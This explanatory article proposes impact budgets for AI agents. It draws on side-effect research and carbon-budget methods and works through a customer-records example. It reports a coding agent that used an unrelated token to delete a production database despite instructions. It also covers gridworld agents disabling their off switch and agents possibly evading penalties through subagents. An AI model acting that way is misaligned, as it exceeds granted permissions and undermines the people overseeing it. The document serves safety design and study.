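# Designing impact budgets for autonomous agents across time and tasks

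## What an impact budget is and why one would be set

An impact budget is a limit on the total unintended change an autonomous agent may cause. An agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing databases, placing orders or sending email. Some of these actions will go wrong or change things nobody wanted changed. Whoever sets an impact budget accepts a fixed amount of this, counts each instance against the budget, and stops the agent or brings in a person when the budget runs out. The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning (the training of software by reward), and in 2026 computer scientists applied it to systems that run many language-model agents at once. Climate policy uses a closely similar idea, and governments have worked with finite totals of emissions for decades.

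### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems, when it ran into a credential that did not match. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's infrastructure provider. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups that Crane could see. It all took nine seconds, and nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab gives the same account from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

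The loss looked enormous at first, because the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Then Railway recovered the data from its offsite disaster backups. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the recovery took about thirty minutes once the two were in touch.

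A backup can restore a database, but not the day that people at many small businesses spent on emergency work, or the Saturday's trade that was disrupted. This lasting damage is called residual loss, the harm that remains after people have undone or compensated for everything they can.

A less certain case from October 2026 left a larger residual loss. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays Swedish press reports that an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of a competition show. The backup had failed but the raw footage survived, so the editors have to cut the season again, and the residual loss is months of editing. The case clearly shows what "residual" means, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, so it is a doubtful example of harm by an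 agent.

PocketOS needed other fixes before an impact budget. A token with narrower permissions or a delay would have blocked the deletion. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours in case someone changed their mind, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Crane also reports that the agent's instructions already forbade destructive commands, so a budget that existed only as another line in those instructions would presumably have failed too. The case for a budget begins with actions that such fixes don't cover, because the agent is allowed to take them, each does a little harm, and nobody would think of blocking them one at a time.

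### A hundred hours of repair work

Suppose a company wants to move its customer records to a new system and gives a coordinator agent ten days to do it. The job has three subtasks: copying the records, merging duplicates, and emailing customers about the change. The coordinator can hand each subtask to a subagent, meaning an agent that another agent creates or instructs to do part of its work. The company is the principal, which means that the agents act for it and it is responsible for their budget.

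A side effect is a change an agent causes that it was not asked to make. If an agent is asked to email customers about a new login page, emailing someone who closed her account two years ago is a side effect. So is merging the records of two different people named J. Andersson.

The company sets a budget of 100 units. Each unit is one hour of staff repair work that remains after everyone has undone what they can. All deductions together may not exceed this fixed total, called the cap. The units deducted for one effect are its charge.

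Say the merging subagent wrongly combines 40 pairs of records. If the old system still holds the originals, a script can split them again and somebody spends an hour checking the result, so the charge is 1. If the originals are gone, the same mistake means staff have to contact 80 customers to find out which details belong to whom. At fifteen minutes each, that takes 20 hours, so the charge is 20. If the emailing subagent sends 3,000 customers a dead link, no one can recall the messages. If one customer in a hundred writes in and each reply takes ten minutes, the charge is 5.

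The company keeps a ledger, a running record of units issued, reserved and spent. Reserved units are set aside for an action that has not happened yet. After the merge and the dead link, the ledger would show 100 units issued, 25 spent and 75 left. If the coordinator had given the merging subagent 40 of the 100 units, those 40 would be its allowance, which is the part of the cap that one agent, subtask or period holds.

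Repair hours are a convenient unit, but they capture only part of an action's impact. Staff might need only ten minutes to deal with a customer's address being leaked to a stranger, yet the leak might matter more than a records error that takes a week to tidy up.

### Effects that last and effects that fade

While the copying subagent reads from the old database, the database slows down for everyone else. It recovers within minutes after the copying stops. The slowdowns don't accumulate, so ten slow mornings leave the system in the same state as one. When an effect fades like this, it is enough to limit its strength at any one moment, here by capping the number of reads per second.

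Wrong merges, by contrast, accumulate, because each one stays until somebody repairs it. Ten of them take about the same work to repair whether they all happen on Monday or are spread over ten days. A cap on the total therefore suits lasting effects like these.

In practice, an effect that fades can cause one that lasts. The PocketOS outage ended and the data came back, but rental firms could not recover the time they spent doing work by hand in the meantime. Similarly, if the slow database causes the company's staff to miss some orders, the hours they spend correcting those orders belong in the ledger, even though the slowness doesn't.

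Climate policy rests on the same distinction. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air centuries from now, so warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, whereas most methane breaks down in about a decade. A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen level, such as 1.5°C. An emissions trading system imposes a finite total on particular companies. A government caps their joint emissions for a period and issues allowances, each of which permits one tonne of emissions. Every company must hand in one allowance for each tonne it has emitted, and companies that are short can buy from those with allowances to spare. The European Union has run such a system since 2005, so regulators have already argued over many of the questions that an impact budget raises, such as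 who gets how much and whether unused permits keep their value. The comparison is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, and the side effects of software have no comparably uniform measure.

### Permissions, spending limits and a ban on all side effects

A permission determines whether an agent may take a certain kind of action at all. If the emailing subagent is allowed to send email, its five-thousandth message is as permissible as its first. Permissions work well against actions that should never happen, like deleting a production database, but they don't stop acceptable mistakes from slowly accumulating.

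A spending limit caps the agent's use of money, computing time, or tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill for language models. Such limits are already routine. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of evidence on coding agents, cites an industry survey in which 98% of cost-management practitioners said they now manage AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier. But the amount an agent consumes is a poor guide to the consequences of its actions. The PocketOS deletion was one short command and must have cost next to nothing. By contrast, the review mentions a benchmark of long coding tasks on which the average run used 27.2 million tokens, and no configuration in the initial study solved more than 30% of the tasks on the first try. A run like that can be very expensive and change nothing outside its test environment.

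Bhati also proposes rationing an agent's autonomy by the human attention it uses, which makes what an agent consumes harder to distinguish from what it causes. In the records example, the agents consume an employee's time when their proposed merges need checking, and they cause extra work when a bad merge needs repair. The same employee may do both jobs, but the company would still want to count the hours separately, since more time spent checking often means less time spent on repairs.

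An agent merging tens of thousands of records will get some merges wrong, so if side effects were forbidden, it would have to stop on the first day or ask a person to approve every merge. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, one argument against very narrow limits on an agent is that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything. The main practical reason for a budget is that it lets the agent keep working and interrupt a person only when the total damage is worth their time. This depends on the charges against the budget being roughly right.

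### How the idea developed

The idea of an impact budget goes back at least to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues that set out a research agenda on accidents in machine learning. One of its examples is a robot that has to carry a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its reward depends only on the box. The paper suggests several remedies, including a penalty for changing the environment and, in passing, a limited "budget" of impact. It doesn't specify the budget's size or unit. In 2018 the researcher Alex Turner put the suggestion into a formula, under which a designer grants the agent a set number of units, each meant to be no larger than the impact of making a single paperclip.

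Both of those proposals build the limit into the agent's own objective. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) instead puts it in trusted software that runs underneath the agents. This software keeps a single budget for each principal, subtracts each action's expected residual loss before the action goes through, and refuses or escalates any action that would exceed what remains. The design is meant to address the risk from many agents acting at once. For example, fifty purchasing agents, each within its own limit, can all respond to the same price alert and together commit their owner to far more than anyone approved.

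Moving the account out of the agent's reach looks right given PocketOS, where the agent broke rules that were in its instructions. The evidence for the rest of the scheme comes mostly from a simulation, and Mohammadi names the pricing of effects as the central unsolved problem. The software's guarantee covers only declared charges. If someone declares a wrong merge as one hour and it really takes five, the account will still balance, but the company will have lost four hours more than it recorded.

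### What OpenAI's published rules require

OpenAI added two rules about agents to its Model Spec in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Both have the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override them.

The first requires an agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand in advance. In the October 2025 version, the scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, when it must stop and ask, and which side effects are acceptable (for example, on time, money, data or access). The agent must ask before stepping outside the scope, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. In one worked example, the model is asked to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, it proposes a total of $4,000 and a deadline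 of 24 hours.

The second rule is that, inside the scope, the agent should keep side effects small and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. If a user asks it to delete six months of promotional email, it should offer to archive the email instead, and it should show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. OpenAI also suggests backups and dry runs before any step the agent cannot undo.

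This is agreement on side effects in advance, which is a step towards an impact budget. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a semi-structured form and suggests fields for the allowed tools, a latest time, a maximum cost, constraints on tools, and free text for everything else. The allowed tools are a permission and the maximum cost is a spending limit, but changes to the world have no unit or running total, only a general duty to keep them down. OpenAI's list of side effects also includes ticket purchases and the tokens a model generates, so it groups consumption with damage.

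An agent that delegates work must ensure that every subagent operates under the same scope. This rule works for permissions, since three subagents can all follow the same ban on deleting files, but it can allow too much when the limit is a quantity. If three subagents each interpret "the same scope" as a limit of 100 hours of repair work, the company has accepted up to 300 hours in total.

The rules appear not to have changed since. OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and its notes on those updates describe changes on other subjects and some small unspecified edits. A later explainer, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, still describes agents as filling in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. However, OpenAI conceded in the October 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document. A company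 that uses these models could write "no more than 100 hours of repair work" into the free-text field today, but the agent would still need a way to work out how many of those hours a wrong merge uses up.

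## Measuring an effect and putting a charge on it

To measure the effect of a wrong merge, the company has to compare its customer database with the one it would have had otherwise. Researchers call a formula for this comparison an impact measure. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) split it into two choices that a designer can make separately, the baseline and the deviation measure, and later researchers have largely kept the split. The baseline is the state of the world that the designer compares with the real one. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference into a number.

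### Choosing a baseline

The easiest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes anything. But during the ten days of the records job, some customers will move and update their own addresses, and measured against the starting state, each update looks like damage. An agent penalized for damage could then improve its score by changing the addresses back.

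Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer who will eat it, and the agent's only job is to reach a goal square. With a starting-state baseline and two of the three deviation measures they tried, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change.

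The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. Customers update their addresses in that world too, so the agent is no longer penalized for those updates. But the results of successful work also count as deviations from the baseline for as long as they last, which can give the agent a reason to undo its work after collecting the reward.

Turner and his coauthors therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which leaves out only the agent's latest action. The agent is then held responsible for each action once, when it happens. This baseline needs forecasts to catch delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt hasn't broken anything yet, and by the time the vase falls off the end, the fall is part of the baseline. So the designer has to compare two forecasts, one with the action and one without it, both assuming that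 the agent stays idle afterward. In the gridworlds, this baseline removed the incentives to interfere with the sushi and to undo finished work.

It still assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing always ends in a crash, so an agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, regard the design of safe baselines for this kind of continuous control as an open problem. The records job has the same problem halfway through the copying, when some customers exist only in the new system and others only in the old one. An agent that simply stopped there would leave a mess, and quite careless ways of finishing would look fine by comparison. A better baseline would be an orderly stop, in which the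 agent completes the current batch and hands over to a person, but somebody has to write that procedure for each job.

### Measuring the distance from the baseline

One simple deviation measure, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Its flaw is that it reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as there is no way back, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one.

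Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at all the states the agent could still bring about. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there, and in between it falls with the number of steps. If s is the current state, s′ is the baseline and S is the set of all possible states, then

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S.

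The designer goes through every possible state, notes how much harder it has become to reach, ignores any state that has become easier to reach, and takes the average.

Suppose a room has two vases, which the agent can break but not mend, and ignore the number of steps. There are four possible arrangements, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact. If it breaks one vase, two arrangements are out of reach and the measure is 1/2. If it breaks the second, three are out of reach and the measure is 3/4, so the second vase adds only half as much as the first. In a room with more vases, each break would add half the charge of the one before. This ranks outcomes sensibly but suits a ledger badly, because staff take about as long to sort out the fortieth wrong merge as the first.

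Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The idea, due to Turner, is that an agent has had an impact if it has changed how well it could achieve various goals, including ones it doesn't have. If G is a set of goals and V(g, s) is the best score that the agent could get on goal g from state s, then

d(s; s′) = (1/|G|) × Σ |V(g, s′) − V(g, s)|, summed over every goal g in G.

With the two goals "keep the left vase intact" and "keep the right vase intact", each broken vase adds exactly 1/2 to the total charge, so the charges are additive, as they must be in a ledger. However, if the designer forgets to list the right vase, breaking it adds no charge.

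The vertical bars make gains count as well as losses. An agent that obtains an administrator's password can do better at almost any goal, and the formula treats that as a large impact. In one gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues let the agent disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled it when the penalty covered only lost abilities, but not when it also covered gained ones. However, penalizing both can also discourage changes people want.

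Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises an agent by this amount. Neither formula distinguishes side effects from effects the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. They leave it to the designer to set the penalty's weight low enough that the agent will still make the omelette, but high enough that it won't break a vase to shorten its walk slightly.

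### Turner's budget of paperclips

In 2018 Turner built a complete impact budget out of attainable utility. The agent scores outcomes on its own task from 0 to 1. Before acting, it estimates how well it could pursue each goal in a large set of other goals if it took the action and if it did nothing. The weighted sum of the differences is the action's penalty. The ideal set includes every goal that a computer program could express, so nobody could calculate the penalty exactly, but Turner expected a modest selection of goals to be enough in practice.

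The penalty has no natural scale, so Turner set one with a reference action. The designer gives the agent a device that makes one paperclip when it receives a signal, and the penalty for sending the signal becomes the unit. The agent re-estimates the unit at every step. It could allow itself more impact by making the signal more disruptive. To guard against this, any action the agent expects to raise the unit gets a penalty large enough to outweigh the action's benefit, and the unit is always the smallest positive value the agent has calculated so far.

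The designer then chooses a limit of N units, and the agent rates each plan by

score = task score − Σ penalty of each action / (N × unit).

The task score can't exceed 1, so a plan that the agent expects to use more than N units scores below zero, while doing nothing never does. In one of Turner's examples, N is 1, the unit is 0.5, and the task is to get a square of floor painted. The set contains four goals: the floor is painted, the floor is unpainted, the agent is in a closet, and the agent is outside the closet. Knocking over a bucket of paint rules out one of the four, so the penalty is 1/4, or half a unit, and the plan scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Walking into the closet through a one-way door rules out two of the four, so the penalty is 1/2, or one unit, and the plan scores 0 − 1 = −1 because nothing gets painted. The agent therefore knocks over the bucket and then stays where it is.

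If the agent considered only future penalties, it could exceed its budget through bad luck. For example, pressing a button might complete the task only some of the time, and each press might use a tenth of the budget. The agent would never plan a very long series of presses, but it could plan another press after each failure and so continue forever. Turner prevented this by keeping a record of past impacts, which the agent subtracts from the score of any plan that involves doing something. The subtraction doesn't apply to a plan to do nothing, so an agent that has used up its budget stops.

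The record resets to zero at the end of each epoch, which should be much longer than the agent's planning horizon. Turner gives a hundred years as an example. He listed the epoch among the design's weak points, because the penalty captures less and less of an action's long-term effect as the end of the epoch approaches, and an agent might find a way to delay an effect until the next one.

Turner also charged the agent for each action separately, instead of comparing the whole plan with inaction at the end. The total is a sum of absolute values, so it never decreases, and the agent can't lower it by covering up earlier damage. Splitting one large action into many small ones doesn't reduce the total either. The drawback is that genuine repairs don't lower it.

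The design has nearly everything the company's ledger needs, but it relies on the agent's own forecasts. Critics later argued that an agent could avoid the penalty by building a subagent. A more practical problem is that nobody at the company knows how many paperclips a wrong merge is worth, so they couldn't say what a limit of 100 units would allow.

### What penalties did in SafeLife

Tests in larger environments covered only penalties, not Turner's unit or limit. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. The board also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the score but that a careful agent would leave alone. Some levels also have "spawners" that keep producing yellow cells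 at random.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. The penalty was easy to compute, but they expected it to work poorly on boards that change by themselves. It helped a little on still boards. In the removal task, a moderate penalty cut damage to green patterns from 27% to 19% of the possible amount, but the share of the task agents completed also fell, from 76% to 70%.

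The penalty backfired on boards with spawners. In the removal task, the measured damage to yellow patterns was 0.09 without a penalty, roughly what chance alone produces, and 0.91 with the mildest penalty tested. The damage rose because the agents kept destroying new growth to return the board to its starting state, which is the sushi problem on a larger scale. In another task, where the agent only had to find the exit, even a small penalty reduced its success rate from 64.0% to 6.7% and did not protect the green patterns at all.

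A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in the same game, comparing each action with doing nothing. They replaced the huge set of goals with a single one that no person had designed, which was to make a number high that a small trained network computed from what the agent saw. When agents had to build patterns on a board with spawners, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without a penalty. Agents with the crude starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on that task.

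The other results were mixed. AUP prevented only about a quarter of the side effects in a removal task and 37% in a crowded building task, where it also earned less reward. The crude penalty prevented more damage on these boards, where only the agent moves, but it reduced reward more. A poor baseline may therefore go unnoticed until a task includes something else that moves. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same boards used for training, and the agents stopped moving when the penalty's weight was high enough.

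That weight is hard to find. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who lowers it step by step may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the same kind of penalty to language-model agents. It uses scores from several overseers instead of goals, and it adjusts the weight as losses occur. None of these versions keeps a running total against a cap.

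### Charging for what recovery cannot restore

The agent ledgers of 2026 charge each type of action for its residual loss instead of using a universal measure of impact. In Mohammadi's scheme, the charge is a high quantile of that loss, an amount the loss stays below in, say, 95% of cases.

When the simulated purchasing agents buy something, the buyer can recover three quarters of the cost on average, but sometimes much less. In 95% of cases, the loss is no more than 52% of the purchase's value. A $50,000 purchase therefore gets a charge of $26,000, although the average loss is $12,500. Because the charges are this cautious, a full ledger corresponds on average to real losses of just under half the cap, if every charge is correct.

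The first charge for each type of action comes from a cautious upper limit in the tool's specification. The operator can then refine it by replaying past activity and check it against receipts that show how much money came back. If the software cannot classify an action, it applies the highest charge among the types that might fit. Charges should err on the high side because the ledger doesn't reveal when one is too low. This method still uses a baseline, roughly the stepwise one, because it measures the loss against a world where this one purchase never happened.

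*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a simpler charge for military agents. Every tool call gets an irreversibility score from 0 to 1. A read-only database query scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The scores depend on whether someone can reverse the change, how many people or things it affects, and how urgently someone would have to reverse it. The agent keeps a running total of the scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent has to pause until a human authorises it to continue.

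This is easy to understand and audit, but the ceiling of 1 has the same problem as unreachability, because an action a hundred times worse than one scored 1 can't score any higher. In Sahoo's worked scenario, each surveillance drone has a budget of 5. Under this scoring, a drone could take five of the most serious actions before pausing, or fifty minor ones at 0.1 each. The pause also comes after the action that reaches the limit, so that action can exceed it. Sahoo presents the scenario as an illustration and says the framework's measures still need calibrating.

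Reversibility is hard to rate. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools for agents into five classes, from R0 for read-only calls to R4 for effects, such as disclosure, that no backup can undo. An effect counts as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, an agent or person already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. One of the two authors then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the original class and 67 were more severe. The review wasn't independent, so this isn't an error rate, but some of the disagreement came from questions that a company would also face, such as whether to count an outsider who might have noticed the change.

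*POLAR* (2026) scores actions by how reversible they are. An action with an exact inverse gets a set weight, one that can only be compensated for loses a fraction of that weight, and one that uses something up for good gets zero. This kind of score could help set the charge for a wrong merge, but it leaves out the number of customers involved and doesn't give the hours that the ledger needs.

### Adding up unlike effects

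Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where an AI system is rewarded for production and penalised for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a lot of harmless oxygen and another produces a little poison. Because the penalty depends only on mass, the system has a reason to prefer the poison. Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help, since a large one would make the system stop production and a small one still favours the reaction that makes poison. The designer needs an exchange rate between oxygen and poison.

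Climate policy has such a rate for greenhouse gases. Governments report emissions in tonnes of CO2-equivalent, usually converted using GWP100, the global warming potential over a hundred years. This is the heat that a tonne of a gas traps over a century, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps. Physics doesn't determine the right period, but the choice changes the rate. Methane's is about 28 over a hundred years and about 80 over twenty, because methane is short-lived and the longer period dilutes its effect.

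Critics object that GWP100 misstates how short-lived gases affect temperature. Suppose a herd of cattle has emitted one tonne of methane a year for decades. Old methane now breaks down about as fast as the herd adds more, so the amount in the air is steady and causes little further warming. GWP100 still counts the herd's emissions as 28 tonnes of CO2-equivalent every year, as if the methane were accumulating. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that over twenty years GWP100 overstates the warming from steady methane emissions by a factor of three to four, and understates the warming from a new source by a factor of four to five.

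In 2018 a group of climate scientists proposed an alternative called GWP*, which depends mainly on how emissions have changed. In a version from 2019, the formula for methane is

CO2-equivalent = 28 × (4 × emissions now − 3.75 × emissions twenty years ago).

The old herd comes to 7 tonnes a year and the new one to 112 tonnes a year for its first twenty years. This method tracks the temperature much better, but it is an awkward basis for charging people. A country with a huge herd can shrink it by 7% over twenty years and report negative emissions, while a country just starting to keep cattle is charged the full rate. A ledger for software agents that charged mainly for increases would have the same problem, because the agent that had been the greatest nuisance for longest would be charged the least to continue.

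The rest of the GWP* argument applies only partly to the company's budget. Climate targets concern temperature, and the old herd gets a low figure because steady methane emissions roughly hold the temperature where it is. The company's budget counts hours, and staff lose more of them every day that a database is slow, so a discount for steadiness would be wrong. The choice of period matters as much here as it does for climate. A morning's outage looks far worse than a leaked address over one week, but the leak may look far worse over five years.

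Scientists can calculate both the 28 and the 80, but governments had to choose between them. A company can divide the work similarly. Its staff can time how long repairs take, but the principal has to judge how many hours of repairs are equivalent to one leaked address, preferably giving some say to the people whose addresses are at risk. In Sahoo's proposal, developers build the classification, procurement agencies verify it, and national regulators set minimum standards for the method. The commander sets only the size of the budget. This separation seems sensible because the person who wants the job finished has an interest in low charges.

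The company can also avoid some exchange rates by keeping several accounts. Mohammadi lets the charge be a list of numbers, for example one each for money, lost data and legal exposure, though the simulations used only money. An action would then have to fit within every account. The drawback is that a job can stop because one account is empty while the others are nearly full.

### Three charges for the records job

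In the records job described earlier, the company charged for mistakes after they happened. For a ledger to block an action, the charge must be set beforehand, when nobody knows which merges are wrong.

Suppose the merging subagent is about to merge 2,000 pairs of records and then delete the originals, and that past batches had an error rate of 2%. The company should expect 40 wrong merges, at half an hour each. If the errors are independent, 95% of batches will have no more than about 50, so the charge is 25 hours. If a single bad matching rule causes many errors at once, the charge should be higher. Once staff have checked the batch, the company can replace the 25 hours in the ledger with the real figure.

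If the subagent keeps the originals, the charge drops to about an hour, with a margin for customers who edit their merged records in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi found in their file tests that restoring a saved copy can erase later work. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or prompt cannot make a past action easier to undo, so the remedy is to change the tools or postpone irreversible steps. Here that means waiting a few weeks before deleting anything, which saves about 24 of the company's 100 hours.

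The second action is the email to 3,000 customers, where a dead link wastes 5 hours. Suppose one mailing in fifty has a dead link. The loss is then zero in 98% of cases, so the 95% quantile is also zero and the ledger would charge nothing. Fifty such mailings would probably include a dead link, with nothing set aside for it. Mohammadi mentions another measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss across the worst 5% of cases. Two fifths of those cases involve a dead link, so the charge would be 2 hours, which is more time than testing the link beforehand would take. The ledger could release the charge once the link turned out to work.

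Finally, the emailing subagent is about to send one J. Andersson a letter containing the other's home address. Cleaning up takes ten minutes, so the charge in repair hours is about 0.2. On Sahoo's scale the leak would presumably score close to 1, but so might the mass email and the deleted originals, though the three are very different. The company could instead charge 10 hours for a leaked address, but then every 10 hours saved on merges would leave room in the budget for one more leak, which few customers would accept. A separate account for leaks, capped at, say, five people, avoids this. The ledger would block the sixth leak even if 90 hours of repair time were left.

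## How large the total should be and who may change it

The company in the records example gave its agents a budget of 100 hours of repair work, but nothing so far explains why the budget should be 100 hours rather than 20 or 500. Climate scientists derive their total from measurements, and their method shows what an agent designer would need to know to do the same.

### How scientists calculate the carbon budget

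Because warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted, anyone who picks a temperature limit can work backwards to a total. The method of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is

remaining budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − expected warming from other pollutants − delayed warming from past CO2) / warming per tonne − allowance for feedbacks.

Feedbacks are natural processes, such as thawing permafrost, that release more carbon as the planet warms. Forster, Walsh and colleagues repeat the calculation every year with new data. Their June 2026 update, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), estimates that human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025 and that other pollutants will add 0.10°C. The best estimate of the delayed warming is zero. For a limit of 1.5°C, that leaves 0.16°C.

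Each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 causes about 0.45°C of warming, so 0.16°C corresponds to about 356 billion tonnes. Because 1.24°C is a ten-year average, the count starts in the middle of that decade, and people emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting those, and 7 billion tonnes for feedbacks, leaves 136 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, and the difference presumably comes from rounding. At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, this budget would last a little over three years.

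If humanity emits another 130 billion tonnes, there is a 50% chance that warming stays below 1.5°C. That probability accounts only for uncertainty about how much warming each tonne causes. The IPCC's likely range for this is 0.27 to 0.63°C per thousand billion tonnes. With the other inputs unchanged, the low end gives a budget of about 370 billion tonnes and the high end about 30 billion.

Forster and colleagues add that the budget could be around 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, an amount larger than the budget itself, depending on how far emissions of other pollutants fall. Their central figure already assumes that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050. When they include further uncertainties, some budgets for a high chance of staying within low temperature limits become negative, meaning the world may already have emitted too much.

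The estimate also jumps from year to year. The 2024 edition gave 200 billion tonnes from the start of that year, and the 2025 and 2026 editions both gave 130. The budget therefore fell by 70 billion tonnes in the first year and not at all in the second, though people emitted about the same amount in both years, a little over 40 billion tonnes. Dividing by 0.45 turns an error of 0.01°C into 22 billion tonnes, so a revision of 0.02°C changes the budget by more than a year of emissions does. In 2026 a new version of a temperature dataset slightly lowered the estimate of past warming, which presumably offset some of the year's emissions.

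Over a longer period, emissions have reduced the carbon budget more than revisions have. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a budget of 500 billion tonnes of CO2 from the start of 2020. It has since shrunk by 370 billion tonnes, about 250 billion of which were emissions. Most of the rest of the reduction comes from better modelling of aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming until the air gets cleaner.

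An agent's budget will be just as unstable when it is nearly spent. If a ledger shows 97 of 100 hours used and the charges are accurate to within 10%, the true balance could be from about 13 hours left to 7 hours overspent.

### Deriving the company's 100 hours

The nearest equivalent in software to 0.45°C per thousand billion tonnes is the number of hours staff spend for each hour the ledger charges. A company can measure this by comparing the ledger with timesheets, but the ratio will hold only for similar jobs and may change whenever the company switches to a new model.

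With that ratio, the company could imitate the climate calculation. Say its staff can spare 160 hours for repairs over the next three months. They need 30 of those hours for old, unrepaired errors and expect to need 20 for mistakes by people and other software, which leaves 110. If staff spend one hour for each hour charged, the company can issue 110 units, and if it keeps back 10 for consequences nobody has thought of, the cap is 100. If staff instead spend 1.25 hours for each hour charged, the cap is 110 / 1.25 − 10 = 78.

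The ratio can also lead a company to set its cap too high. Mohammadi's charges were about twice the average loss, so with charges that cautious, a company could more than double its cap and still expect to lose only 110 hours. But the extra margin is meant for bad months, when one faulty matching rule spoils thousands of merges at once, and a cap based on the average loss would use it up.

The comparison with a carbon budget is weakest on proportionality. Each tonne of CO2 in the budget adds about the same warming, but repeated errors by an agent may do increasing harm. A customer may complain the first time an agent damages their records and leave after the third. Staff who fall behind on repairs may also take longer over each one, because customers keep editing the faulty records. If harm starts to grow faster than the number of errors at some point, the cap should be well below that point.

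A company with no past jobs to learn from could start with a low cap and raise it between jobs, much as Turner proposed gradually raising his agent's limit from a level at which it does nothing. This works only if people notice early mistakes before the next increase, and they are more likely to notice a dead link than a wrong merge.

### A total for lasting effects and a rate for fading ones

Effects that fade need a different calculation. Suppose the copying subagent leaves temporary files on a shared disk, and a clean-up program deletes a tenth of whatever is there every night. If the subagent adds 5 gigabytes a day, the files pile up at first, but they level off at 50 gigabytes, when the program deletes as much each night as the subagent adds each day. In general,

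highest level = amount added per day / fraction that disappears per day.

If the disk has 50 gigabytes to spare, the company can therefore allow 5 gigabytes a day indefinitely. A cap of 100 gigabytes in total would needlessly stop the subagent after 20 days, with only about 44 of the 50 gigabytes in use. Without the clean-up program, any daily rate would eventually fill the disk. That would take ten days at 5 gigabytes a day and fifty days at 1, so only a limit on the total works.

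Whether an effect counts as lasting depends on how long the job takes. The clean-up program makes nearly all the difference over a year. It matters little over a single day, so the company could simply limit the total for a job that short.

The carbon budget accounts for both kinds of effect, but only CO2 counts against it. The calculation above subtracts the expected warming from methane and other pollutants, 0.10°C, from the temperature limit before dividing. The company could treat its slow database similarly, by capping reads per second and subtracting the hours it still expects to lose from the 160. If the limit on the fading effect fails, less remains for everything else, and the large uncertainty about other pollutants shows this risk.

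Lasting effects may also need a rate limit, because a total doesn't limit how fast an agent uses its budget. An agent that can use all 100 hours of its budget in a minute could do so before anyone has time to question its actions.

### From a tolerated risk to a number of attempts

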